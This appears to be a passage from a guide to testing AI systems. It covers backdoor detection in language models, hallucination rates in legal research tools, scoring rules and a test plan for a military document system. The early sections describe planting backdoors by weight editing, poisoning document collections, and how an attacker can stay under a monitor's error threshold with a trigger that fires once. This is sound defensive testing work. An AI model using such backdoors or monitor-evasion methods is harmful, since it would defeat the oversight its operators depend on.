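Reese and colleagues summarise these results as AUCs, but a planner also needs to know what share of clean models a detector would flag. The TrojAI round gives only a loose limit on that share, because its hidden test set had 12 models. Suppose six were clean, and the detector flagged none of them at a threshold its developers had fixed beforehand. The formula for a clean run then gives an upper limit of 39% on the false-alarm rate, at 95% confidence. The same limit applies to the share of poisoned models it misses. BAIT also got a perfect score in a revised version of the round, on its first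 attempt and without tuning, which strengthens the evidence somewhat.

The April 2024 models were also unusually easy to detect. Given the word "mercury", a poisoned model would supply the rest of its trigger, "laboratory thermometer". For a later round, the test team trained models to answer the user's question correctly and then add an advertisement for a made-up product. The models wrote a new advertisement to suit each question, so a detector could no longer rely on finding one fixed sentence.

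This helps explain why Reese and colleagues call language models an unsolved security problem despite the perfect scores. They expect attackers to use concepts or the course of a conversation as triggers, and they consider traditional detection methods obsolete for these models.

As with the sepsis alarm, a larger share of flags will be wrong when real cases are rarer. Half of the TrojAI models were poisoned, but the programme's detectors have found no coordinated attacks in public collections of models. Suppose one downloaded model in 1,000 is poisoned, and a detector catches 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. Only about one in 112 flagged models is poisoned, and about one in 9,000 of those that pass. A flag is therefore a reason to look more closely, for example by trying out the reconstructed trigger, but it is rarely enough reason to reject a model.

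Repairing a poisoned model is harder still. In a leaderboard snapshot from a late 2024 round on language models, the repair method with the best overall score left triggers working 66% of the time on average.

### Planting a backdoor to test the monitor

Testers who can't rule out a backdoor before a model enters service can still check whether anyone would notice its use. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of their report for the US Air Force, treats testing every possible trigger as intractable. It recommends making backdoors hard to plant, mainly through strong computer security, and monitoring models in service for a drop in performance. Testers should then make a model fail with a simulated backdoor and check that the monitor detects the failure.

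For the model that sorts soldiers from civilians, a tester could poison a copy, connect it to the monitor and show it soldiers with patches. The tester records whether the monitor raises an alarm and how many wrong answers the model gives before it does. Running the clean model through the same monitor gives the false-alarm rate. Reese and colleagues describe a way to plant a backdoor in a language model by editing its weights directly. The method uses only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts, and its attack success rate is often close to 100%.

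A pass shows that the monitor can catch that backdoor under those conditions, but it is not evidence that the original model has no backdoor. If the monitor catches all 59 of 59 different planted backdoors, the tester can be 95% confident that it misses at most 5%, but only for the kinds of backdoor tested. A real attacker will try a different kind. The National Academies found that defences designed for known attacks are not effective against novel ones.

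The National Academies propose these monitors for attacks that degrade a model's overall performance, and the monitors can miss an attack that needs only one error. Suppose a monitor checks the last 200 answers and raises an alarm if more than 20 are wrong. If the model normally gets 5% wrong, about 10 of the 200 will already be errors, so an attacker can cause about 10 more without setting off the alarm. An attacker who needs the model to mistake a group of soldiers for civilians just once would go unnoticed. The tester should therefore include planted backdoors that fire only once, and expect the monitor to miss them.

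## Legal research assistants: measuring invented answers

A hallucination, unlike a hidden backdoor, can appear in the answer to any ordinary question, and lawyers have good reason to check for it. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) recounts how a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up.

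Companies that sell legal databases offer research assistants meant to prevent invented answers. The software first searches the database for relevant cases and laws, then passes the texts to a language model together with the question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said the technique reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero" in one of its Westlaw products.

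Magesh, Surani and colleagues made the first systematic test of these claims in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024; published in a journal in 2025). The three tools they tested in the spring of 2024 hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions.

### The Stanford test

The researchers, most of them at Stanford University, collected 202 questions. They registered the set publicly before the test, so that nobody could accuse them of picking questions that the tools got wrong. It contained four kinds:

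- 80 general research questions, some of them from preparation material for the bar exam.
- 70 questions whose answer depends on the place or the date, for instance because a court has overturned an earlier decision.
- 22 questions that rest on a false premise.
- 30 questions about simple facts, such as which judge wrote an opinion.

Recent changes matter because lawyers do much of their research in areas where the law is changing, and a database still holds the texts that state the old rule. The researchers included false premises because chatbots tend to accept a user's mistaken assumption, which is especially dangerous for people without a lawyer. For example, they asked for a case showing that careless government action can violate the right to due process. Lexis+ AI, the LexisNexis tool, responded that only intentional interference can.

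The tools were most accurate on questions with false premises. The marking rules may have helped, because a refusal in which the tool reported finding no relevant sources counted as correct only on these questions.

Legal experts marked every answer by hand. They judged an answer incorrect if it contained any false information. If it was correct, they also checked whether the cited source supported it. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it failed either check. They counted refusals, and correct answers without citations, as incomplete.

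The last column of the table is calculated from the others. It leaves out the incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

GPT-4, which answered without consulting any documents, hallucinated more often than all three legal research assistants. Ask Practical Law AI, a second Thomson Reuters product, searches only articles by the company's own lawyers, so it often cannot answer. Its overall hallucination rate matches that of Lexis+ AI, but almost half of its complete answers are misleading.

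A fourth marker judged 48 of the answers again without seeing the first marks, and agreed with them on 85%. The 15% disagreement is nearly as large as the 17% hallucination rate, so a gap of a few points between two tools would be weak evidence that one hallucinates less.

Part of Westlaw's high rate comes from its longer answers, which contain more statements that can be wrong. They averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI. If errors were spread evenly over the text, Lexis+ AI answers of Westlaw's length would contain a hallucination about 26% of the time (1 − 0.83^(350/219)), and length would explain roughly half of the gap between the two tools.

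The rest seems to have different causes in the two tools. The researchers compared the answers with the documents each tool had retrieved, and linked 47% of the hallucinations in Lexis+ AI to poor retrieval. In Westlaw's tool, they linked 20% to poor retrieval, while 61% involved errors in reasoning about the texts, which better search would do little to prevent. For example, Westlaw's tool generated the claim that a court had recognised players' property rights in the online game Second Life, when the court was only describing what the defendant had announced.

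### What the vendors dispute

The companies and the researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination. When LexisNexis released a new version of its tool after the test, it promised "not perfection" but linked citations free of hallucinations. In practice, this means that each link leads to a real document. Magesh and colleagues reply that a tool could meet this standard by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI described a real case by another judge.

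The choice of versions is also disputed. The results cover tools from early 2024 and do not include the new LexisNexis version. Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to Westlaw's tool and granted it only after the first results came out, so the researchers tested that tool a month later than the others.

A vendor can also object that the questions were unusually hard. Magesh and colleagues agree that their figures don't estimate the error rate in everyday use, because only the vendors know what lawyers ask. But they were testing the claim that hallucinations had nearly disappeared. If questions like theirs made up only a tenth of real use, and Lexis+ AI never erred on the rest, it would still hallucinate on 1.7% of questions, or about one in 60. The vendors could settle the matter by publishing results for a random sample of real questions, with outside experts marking the answers.

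### True answers with the wrong source

A false answer and a true answer with an unsuitable source need different checks. For example, a tool might correctly state that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cite *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, instead of the Supreme Court's decision in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which supports the statement. A marker with a list of right answers would give the tool full marks. Only someone who compares the statement with the cited case would notice the error.

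An answer can also match its source and still be wrong. Lexis+ AI stated that courts judge abortion laws by the "undue burden" standard, which the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. It linked to a real case that described the old standard and that no court had overturned. Because the answer matches the source, a marker has to know the current law to find the error.

Some of these checks take much less work than others. CourtListener, a free database run by the non-profit Free Law Project, can match the citations in a brief against more than 18 million in its collection and flag those it can't find. As Hicks points out, this exposes invented cases but not real cases that the brief misstates, and finding those takes a careful reader. To find out whether later courts have overturned a decision, lawyers use a citator, a service that tracks how courts treat each other's decisions.

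An assistant can also make an error harder to detect by leaving out a citation. Magesh and colleagues repeatedly found Westlaw's tool stating a point from an overturned case without citing the case. They suspect that the software writes the text, then adds citations and omits any case its citator has flagged. A lawyer who checked every citation would miss the false statement because it has no citation to check.

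The Stanford markers checked whether sources supported an answer only when the answer was correct. Their results therefore don't show how many of the false answers a comparison with the source would have caught. A planner who wants to know whether that easier check is enough should record separately whether each answer is true and whether its source supports it.

### Invented cases in court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about filings that contain AI-generated falsehoods. It held 2,334 cases in November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people who represented themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks. A separate British list reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

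The number of new cases has begun to fall. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by 23 November, which suggests about 200 for the quarter, although late reports will probably raise that figure. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better models and tools, and doesn't consider the total large.

These counts can't be turned into an error rate because no one knows how many filings people write with AI. Use is probably growing. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If use is growing, the error rate per AI-assisted filing has fallen faster than the number of cases. That fits Charlotin's explanation, but it would also fit if more lawyers were looking up their citations before filing.

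The database also captures invented cases much better than real cases cited for the wrong point. An opposing lawyer who can't find a case will tell the judge, but a misused real case may go unnoticed. Later tests by Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, suggest that errors of this less visible kind persist. When AI models wrote briefs, even the strongest models sometimes made mistakes that a citation lookup wouldn't find, such as relying on decisions that courts had set aside, conceding points that the client didn't need to give up, or dropping good arguments from earlier filings.

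### Why models guess

The first stage of training leaves a model prone to inventing facts, as *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) also found, but a finished product need not give false answers. Kalai and colleagues point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model makes no errors if it always replies "I don't know". They argue that models seldom reply that way because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or an abstention.

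Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a one in four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The first abstains on the 40 it doesn't know and scores 60. The second guesses, gets 10 more right and 30 wrong, and scores 70. A developer who trains models to do well on tests scored this way will end up with one that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalising abstention. One scoring rule that does this starts from a confidence threshold t and gives

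- +1 for a correct answer,
- 0 for an abstention,
- −t/(1 − t) for an error.

If a model has a probability c of being right, the score it can expect from answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero only when c is greater than t, so a model gains points on average only by answering above the threshold. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 90% sure can expect 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points from answering, while one that is 50% sure can expect 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 and should abstain. The model that guessed on everything now scores 70 − 90 = −20, and the one that abstained still scores 60.

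Applying the rule to the Stanford results, with incomplete answers counted as abstentions, changes the order of the tools. Westlaw's tool beats Ask Practical Law AI on accuracy alone, 42 to 20, but with t = 0.75 it scores 42 − 99 = −57, below Ask Practical Law AI's 20 − 51 = −31. Lexis+ AI scores 65 − 51 = 14, so it is the only one of the three that does better than not answering.

The tester should set the threshold, t, according to the harm that errors cause. If a right answer saves a lawyer one hour and a wrong one wastes three, t = 0.75 is suitable. If a wrong one wastes 19 hours, t should be 0.95. The tester should also tell the model the penalty for a wrong answer, because when it should abstain depends on that penalty.

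The rule can expose a model's inaccurate confidence, but the developer still has to correct it. A model that is 90% sure of answers that are right only 60% of the time will keep answering at t = 0.75 and lose an average of 0.6 points per answer. A model can score zero by refusing every question, so the tester should report the share of questions answered next to the score.

### Current hallucination rates

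Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes a "hallucination rate" for them. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it abstained from or answered partly correctly. A rate of 50% therefore doesn't mean that half of all answers are wrong.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from October, gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

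The number of wrong answers depends on the model's accuracy as well as this rate. If we assume that GPT-6.2 Astra answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, 30 remain. At its rate of 59%, it would get about 18 of those wrong and abstain or give a partial answer on the other 12.

The table does the same for other models. The firm published the accuracy of the two Gemini models and of Claude Fable 5.2. The accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 follows from its hallucination rate and its net score of 48, which is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones per 100 questions. The hallucination rate of Claude Fable 5.2 follows from its accuracy and its net score of 67.

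| Model | Hallucination rate | Correct per 100 | Wrong per 100 | Score at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 70 (assumed) | 18 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57% | 79 | 12 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65 | 17 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58 | 5 | 44 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48 | 2 | 42 |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Claude Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly. At t = 0.75, Fable 5.2 scores about the same as the two Gemini models, which answer fewer questions correctly and abstain far more. At t = 0.9, where each wrong answer loses 9 points, it would fall to −29, while Gemini 4 Carbon would score 16 and Gemini 4 Argon 29. A firm that asks a model for ideas could sensibly choose a different model from a firm that copies its answers into contracts.

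The firm's own net score corresponds to t = 0.5, since an error there costs one point. That is lenient for legal work.

Hallucination rates have fallen considerably, though not steadily. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81% for GPT-5, or about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a drop from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra has a higher rate than GPT-6 Astra. Exact comparisons across these dates are risky because the firm removed the easiest questions from the test in October.

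These questions test a model's recall in law and five other fields. A legal assistant that looks up documents may do better, or it may fail in other ways, so the rates can't replace testing the assistant itself. Artificial Analysis also runs a test with Harvey that uses 120 private legal tasks and is closer to practice. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every requirement.

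### Looking for disagreement between repeated answers

A hospital or law firm can't have an expert check every answer, so it may want software that flags the doubtful ones. One approach is to ask the same question several times, because a model that is guessing often gives different answers. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

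Semantic entropy, a method from researchers at the University of Oxford, turns this into a number:

1. The software asks the same question several times, with some randomness in how the model picks its words.
2. A second model groups the answers by meaning, so that "30 days" and "thirty days" fall into one group.
3. The software calculates the share p of answers in each group, and from these the entropy, −Σ p ln p.
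4. If the entropy is above a chosen limit, it flags the answer or withholds it.

Suppose a lawyer asks for the deadline to file an appeal. If nine of ten answers give 30 days and one gives 60, the entropy is 0.33. If the answers split four, three, two and one among four deadlines, it is 1.28. With a limit of 1, the software would flag only the second case. Without the grouping step, the software would count differences in wording as doubt and flag many good answers.

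The method requires no documents or list of right answers, but it multiplies the computation needed for each question. It also raises false alarms on questions with many good answers, such as a request for a notable opinion by a well-known judge.

The method fails worst when the model makes the same error every time. If the search step retrieves the same overturned case for each attempt, ten answers will agree, the entropy will be zero, and the software will give a false statement the best possible score. A poisoned document has the same effect. The method is therefore least useful under the kind of distribution shift lawyers care about most, when a court changes the law and the model keeps repeating the old rule. A planner can measure this weakness by running the method on questions about recently overturned cases and counting the false answers it accepts.

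Magesh and colleagues decided against letting the legal tools check themselves in their test and had people judge every answer. That was the right way to measure the error rate. In everyday use, though, the choice is often between a self-check that flags errors imperfectly and no flags at all. A self-check that catches half of the errors is worth having as long as users know that it misses the rest.

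### Withholding doubtful claims

Semantic entropy gives no promise about how many errors remain. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, can give one by removing the least certain claims from an answer. A version for language models works as follows:

1. The tester collects answers to n sample questions and splits each answer into separate claims.
2. Software gives every claim a confidence score, such as the share of repeated answers that contain it.
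3. Experts mark each claim true or false. For every answer, the tester notes the highest score that a false claim received, or zero if there was none.
4. The tester sorts these n numbers from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the accepted risk. This number is the cut-off.
5. In service, the software shows only claims that score above the cut-off.

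With 99 sample questions and an accepted risk of 10%, the cut-off is the 90th number. If the cut-off is 0.8 and a new answer contains claims with scores of 0.95, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, the user sees only the first two.

The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. If a new question comes from the same source as the 99 sample questions, the highest score of a false claim in its answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. A false claim can get through only if that score lands above the 90th number, and the chance of that is at most 10 in 100. At least 90% of answers will therefore contain no false claims. Unlike the bound from a clean run, this guarantee works for a model that makes many errors, because the software hides most of them.

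Removing claims deprives users of information. An answer with no claims left satisfies the guarantee, so the tester must also report how much text remains. Removing a claim can also make a true answer misleading. Lexis+ AI once described a Missouri law against camping on state land without saying that the state's highest court had struck it down, although it cited the case. An answer that mentioned both the law and the ruling could become just as misleading if the claim about the ruling fell below the cut-off.

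Experts also have to decide what "true" means before they mark the claims. If they ignore the cited sources, the guarantee covers false statements but not true ones that cite the wrong case. They can cover both errors by accepting a claim only if it is true and its source supports it.

The 90% is an average over all questions. Suppose 80% of questions concern settled law and 95% of those answers are free of false claims, while the other 20% concern recent changes and only 70% of those answers are. The average is the promised 90% (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70%), but a lawyer who works in a fast-moving field gets answers free of false claims only 70% of the time. The tester can set a separate cut-off for each kind of question, but experts must then mark a separate sample for each.

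Distribution shift can break the guarantee. With the same figures, if a major court decision raises the share of questions about recent changes from 20% to 60%, the average drops to 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%. Twice as many answers then contain a false claim, even though the software hides claims exactly as before. If the tester knows the new mix, weighting the sample questions to match it can restore the guarantee.

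Weighting doesn't help when the right answers have changed. Claims that experts marked true last year may now be false, and they may still have high scores because the model repeats them every time. The experts then have to mark the affected claims again, and the tester has to recalculate the cut-off. Until then, the safest course is for the assistant to abstain on that area of law.

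## A test plan for a military document-answering system

Like the legal research assistants, a military system can search a collection of documents and pass what it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. The US Department of Defense's manual requires planners to prioritise test cases, but it gives no rule for ordering them and doesn't cover generative AI. *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (O'Brien, 2025) fills part of this gap with tables of conditions that a tester could vary. O'Brien was previously a chief evaluator at the Army Evaluation Center.

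In this example, an army depot wants such a system to answer questions about vehicle maintenance and ammunition storage. The collection holds several thousand regulations and manuals, some of them scans of old paper copies. An expert needs ten minutes to check an answer, and the test team has about 67 hours of expert time, enough to check 400 answers.

### What to vary

O'Brien's tables and categories cover six groups of conditions:

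- Users differ in experience, knowledge of the subject, workload and deadlines.
- Prompts, the questions that users type, may contain typos, jargon, false premises, several instructions at once or a request for forbidden information.
- Tasks range from looking up a definition to summarising a complicated subject. O'Brien suggests breaking each task into mental steps and ranking the tasks by difficulty.
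- Documents differ in file type, scan quality, layout, date and authority, and some contain errors.
- The system consists of the language model and the software around it. Testers keep it fixed during a test and repeat the test after an update.
- Answers differ in what they require. One may come from a single page, while another combines several documents or has to contradict the user.

Each condition becomes a factor, and the values it can take become that factor's levels, so a planner can treat very different threats in the same way. O'Brien's factor for incorrect information in a document has levels that include "obsolete", "contradicted" and "poison". Another factor is whether the collection covers the topic at all.

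For the depot, the tester can create these levels by adding a rival document alongside the correct one. For "obsolete", the rival is a withdrawn edition of the same manual. For "contradicted", it is a memo from another office that gives a different figure. For "poisoned", it is a forged copy in which the tester has changed a safety distance from 400 metres to 40. The correct document stays in the collection at all three levels, so the system can always find the right answer and markers can agree on what counts as a failure. For an absent topic, the tester asks about something that no document covers. The system should then abstain, and O'Brien counts "I don't know" as a success.

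False premises should be a separate factor because training on human ratings can reward a language model for agreeing with people, so it may accept a user's mistake. O'Brien recommends including questions whose correct answer is "no", questions that contain a false assertion, and questions with words such as "except". For typos, O'Brien recommends asking the same question with and without the typo.

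Testers should start a new conversation for each question, because earlier questions can influence later answers. They should also be careful about using another language model to mark the answers. Suppose the depot's system gets 2% of answers wrong, and the marking model catches 80% of the wrong answers but also marks 5% of the right ones as wrong. The measured failure rate would be 0.02 × 80% + 0.98 × 5% = 6.5%, more than three times the true rate. O'Brien considers model markers suitable for simple questions with exactly one right answer, and prefers a jury of experts for summaries and reasoning.

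### From 864 combinations to 18

The depot's planner chooses seven factors:

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Typo in a key term | no, yes |
| False premise | no, yes |
| Topic present in the collection | yes, no |
| Document defect | none, obsolete, contradicted, poisoned |
| Scan quality | digital original, good scan, poor scan |
| Documents needed for the answer | 1, 2, 3 or more |
| User experience | novice, mid-career, expert |

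There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 864 combinations. Marking one answer for each would take 144 hours, more than twice the budget, and each additional factor with three levels would triple the total. In a larger example from *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026), eight factors with five levels each have over 390,000 combinations, which would take more than 20 days to run at five seconds per test.

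A pairwise covering array is much smaller because it only has to include every pair of levels. The factors with the most levels determine its minimum size. Document defect has four levels and scan quality has three, which makes 12 pairs. Each test can contain only one of these pairs, so the planner needs at least 12 tests. Covering every triple takes at least 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 tests.

Such arrays work well if most failures depend on only a few factors. *TestifAI* (2026), which presents a method for testing image and text models, states this assumption explicitly. The evidence for it comes from ordinary software. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier analyses of fault reports in which testing all pairs could detect over 70% of faults and testing all triples about 90%.

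#### Impossible combinations

Some of the 864 combinations make no sense. If no document covers a topic, the tester can't vary scan quality, document defects or the number of documents needed. The 432 combinations with an absent topic therefore reduce to 12, which differ only in typo, false premise and user experience. Adding the 432 combinations in which the topic is present gives a total of 444.

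A covering array needs to include only the valid pairs. Qin and colleagues illustrate this with a program that runs on three operating systems, three browsers, two kinds of network and two databases. One rule excludes 2 of the 36 combinations, and nine of the remaining 34 are enough to cover every valid pair.

The planner shouldn't build an array for all seven factors and then delete the impossible tests. Each test covers 21 pairs, so deleting one may also remove valid pairs that appear nowhere else. It is safer to build one array for topics that are present and another for topics that are absent. These 12 tests cover every pair when the topic is present:

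| Test | Defect | Scan | Documents needed | User | Typo | False premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Digital | 1 | Novice | No | No |
| 2 | None | Good | 2 | Mid-career | Yes | No |
| 3 | None | Poor | 3+ | Expert | No | Yes |
| 4 | Obsolete | Digital | 2 | Expert | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Obsolete | Good | 3+ | Novice | No | Yes |
| 6 | Obsolete | Poor | 1 | Mid-career | Yes | No |
| 7 | Contradicted | Digital | 3+ | Mid-career | No | No |
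| 8 | Contradicted | Good | 1 | Expert | Yes | Yes |
| 9 | Contradicted | Poor | 2 | Novice | No | No |
| 10 | Poisoned | Digital | 1 | Mid-career | Yes | Yes |
| 11 | Poisoned | Good | 2 | Expert | No | No |
| 12 | Poisoned | Poor | 3+ | Novice | Yes | Yes |

For example, poor scans appear with every defect, every number of documents and every kind of user, and with and without typos and false premises. The planner adds six tests for absent topics. In these, each kind of user asks two questions, one with a typo and one without, and one of the two contains a false premise. The 18 tests cover all 143 valid pairs.

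#### What the array can miss

A language model can answer two similar questions differently, so one correct answer doesn't show that a combination is safe. The planner therefore writes five questions on different subjects for each test, which uses 90 of the 400 answers. If the system fails on 30% of questions of a certain kind, asking five of them has an 83% chance of exposing the problem, compared with 30% for asking one.

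The array can also miss failures that occur only when three factors are at particular levels together. When the topic is present, there are 439 possible triples of levels, and 12 tests can cover at most 240 of them.

Much depends on how the planner defines the factors, as Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues (2023) point out in *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*. Suppose the planner merges defect and scan quality into one factor, "document condition", with 12 levels. Covering every pair then takes at least 12 × 3 = 36 tests, because each combination of defect and scan quality has to appear with each of the three numbers of documents. Both designs are pairwise, but the one with the merged factor also covers many triples. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about pictures, makes the same point about factors that combine a type of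 change with its strength.

The study also suggests a way to check a small array. It uses its complete set of tests as a reference to show which failures a reduced set would have missed. The depot could do this for failures that a program can recognise, such as citing a withdrawn edition. It would run all 444 combinations once and count how many of these failures the 18 tests find.

### Spending the rest of the budget by risk

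The planner sets aside 100 answers for a random sample, which leaves 210 for the combinations that matter most. Lanus, Meno and Freeman (2025), in *Tailorable Risk-Informed AI Test and Evaluation Strategy (TRAITES) Framework*, describe testing as a way to reduce mission risk. The planner can decide which risks to reduce first by using the same score as for road scenarios, exposure × chance of failure × severity.

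The numbers in this table are invented. Exposure is the number of times the situation arises in 10,000 questions. A severity of 1 means a user loses a few minutes, and 50 means soldiers may store ammunition too close to a building.

| Situation | Exposure | Chance of failure | Severity | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A novice makes a typo, and one current digital document holds the answer | 2,000 | 1% | 1 | 20 |
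| The answer needs two poorly scanned documents, and the collection also holds an obsolete edition | 30 | 20% | 50 | 300 |

The obsolete edition comes first, although the typo is 67 times as common. This order is fairly robust, because the obsolete edition would score 30 even if the chance of failure with it were only 2%.

The planner can update the chance of failure as results come in. One simple method treats the initial guess of 20% as if it came from five earlier tests with one failure. After n new tests with k failures, the estimate is

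(k + 1) / (n + 5)

If 20 new tests produce no failures, the estimate falls to 1/25, or 4%, and the expected harm to 60. If they produce one failure, the estimate is 8% and the expected harm 120. The system would have to pass about 70 tests in a row before the expected harm fell to 20, the same as the typo's. A planner who is more confident in the initial guess can treat it as the result of more than five tests, which makes the estimate change more slowly.

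The score doesn't work for poisoned documents, because an attacker decides how often they appear. If no forgeries have been found so far, the planner would enter an exposure of zero and never test the system against them. It is better to assume that one forged document has entered the collection and to reserve a fixed number of tests for that case, perhaps 30 of the 210.

### Letting early failures direct later tests

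The planner can choose some of the 210 questions after seeing early results. A failure in the array shows that some combination of factors causes a problem, and a few more tests can identify those factors.

Suppose the system fails on four of the five questions in test 5, in which a novice asks a question with a false premise, the answer needs three well-scanned documents, and the collection also holds an obsolete edition. The tester changes one factor at a time to an easier level and asks five questions each time:

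| Change | Failures out of 5 |
|---|---|
| No false premise | 4 |
| Digital originals instead of scans | 4 |
| Expert instead of novice | 3 |
| One document needed instead of three | 1 |
| Obsolete edition removed | 0 |

In this invented example, the system seems to use the old edition when it combines several documents. The tester should confirm this with new questions, because five answers per change is a small sample. Even if the change had no effect, a split of four failures to none would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The next tests can then cover other manuals with old editions, and the planner can raise the estimated chance of failure for all similar combinations.

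If the tester follows up only known failures, the tests may keep finding the same fault. *Adaptive testing* addresses this by choosing the next question partly for how much it differs from earlier ones. *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications* (2025) reports that choosing tests this way found more failures within a limited budget, in experiments on 46 prompt templates (standard instructions that an application combines with the user's text). The depot's planner could work in rounds of 30, with 20 questions for the highest scores and 10 for combinations unlike any tested so far.

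#### The random share

The planner uses the 100 random questions to estimate the system's overall failure rate, because the tests chosen by risk can't be used for that. The planner draws these questions from those that depot staff ask in a pilot, before seeing any results, and asks all of them whatever happens in the other tests. Drawing at random from the 444 combinations wouldn't give a sound estimate, since some combinations are far more common than others.

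Suppose the system fails on 4 of the 100 random questions and on 60 of the other 300. The best estimate of the failure rate in use is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 10%. Pooling all the tests would give 64/400, or 16%, which has no useful meaning. In principle, a planner could correct the other results by importance sampling, but would need to know how likely each question was to be chosen. That probability is hard to calculate when each choice depends on earlier answers.

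The random share also protects against gaps in the planner's list of factors. For example, none of the seven factors covers tables or diagrams, which O'Brien lists as common problems. If depot staff often ask about figures in tables, the random share will include some of those questions.

The drawback is that a quarter of the budget goes to questions the system mostly handles correctly. A team that needs only to find faults before the next version could reasonably give these questions a smaller share, but then it couldn't promise users much about the failure rate. If no failures occur, the upper bound on that rate is about three times as high with 30 random questions as with 100.

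### Whether prioritisation finds faults sooner

Researchers have tested several ways to choose or order tests, though mostly on ordinary programs and on classifiers.

#### Covering combinations

Qin and colleagues examined whether test sets that cover more combinations find more faults. They built more than 270,000 sets of 2 to 50 tests for eight open-source programs, including the Linux kernel. Five programs contained artificial faults and three contained real ones. Of the measures they compared, the share of three-way combinations covered best predicted how many faults a set found.

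On average, this measure explained 59% of the variation in the number of faults that randomly built test sets found. The figure ranged from 4% for one setup of the compression program gzip to 95% for one setup of the search program grep, excluding one setup with too few test sets to judge. Part of the relationship probably reflects the size of the test sets, since larger sets cover more combinations and find more faults however the tester chooses the tests. The study supports covering triples when the budget allows it, but it doesn't show that coverage predicts failures in a language model.

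Sorokin and colleagues compared combinatorial tests with a guided search on applications that use language models. One application was an in-car assistant that, similar to the depot's system, looks up restaurants and other places in a database. A program chose features such as the type of place, the tone and the number of misspellings, and a language model wrote a request with those features. Rules removed impossible combinations, such as a type of food in a request for car repairs. The search then mixed and altered the features of the requests that had come closest to causing a failure.

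In over a million tests across 18 configurations, the guided searches found substantially more failures than random or combinatorial tests in nearly all cases. The search in the researchers' earlier framework, *STELLAR* (2026), had concentrated on the regions with the most failures, so they added a reward for requests that differed from earlier failures. With this reward, the search found fewer failures but more types of failure.

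These results support step-by-step testing, but the depot can't copy the method directly. The searches needed language models to mark most of the answers, while the depot has 400 answers from experts. At the depot, a guided search is most useful for finding suspicious questions with little effort, so that an expert can check them.

#### Uncertainty and novelty

Other methods order tests by how the model responds to them, so that experts can mark the most suspicious answers first. A classifier gives each category a probability. An uncertainty score called DeepGini combines these probabilities:

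DeepGini = 1 − Σ p²

An input with probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 has a score of about 0.19. An input with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has a score of 0.62, so the expert checks it first. A simpler score is one minus the highest probability, which gives 0.1 and 0.5 for the same two inputs.

A novelty score instead measures how much the model's internal activity on an input differs from its activity on the training data. Testers who use neuron coverage prioritize inputs that activate many of the model's internal units, much as programmers try to run every line of a program when testing it.

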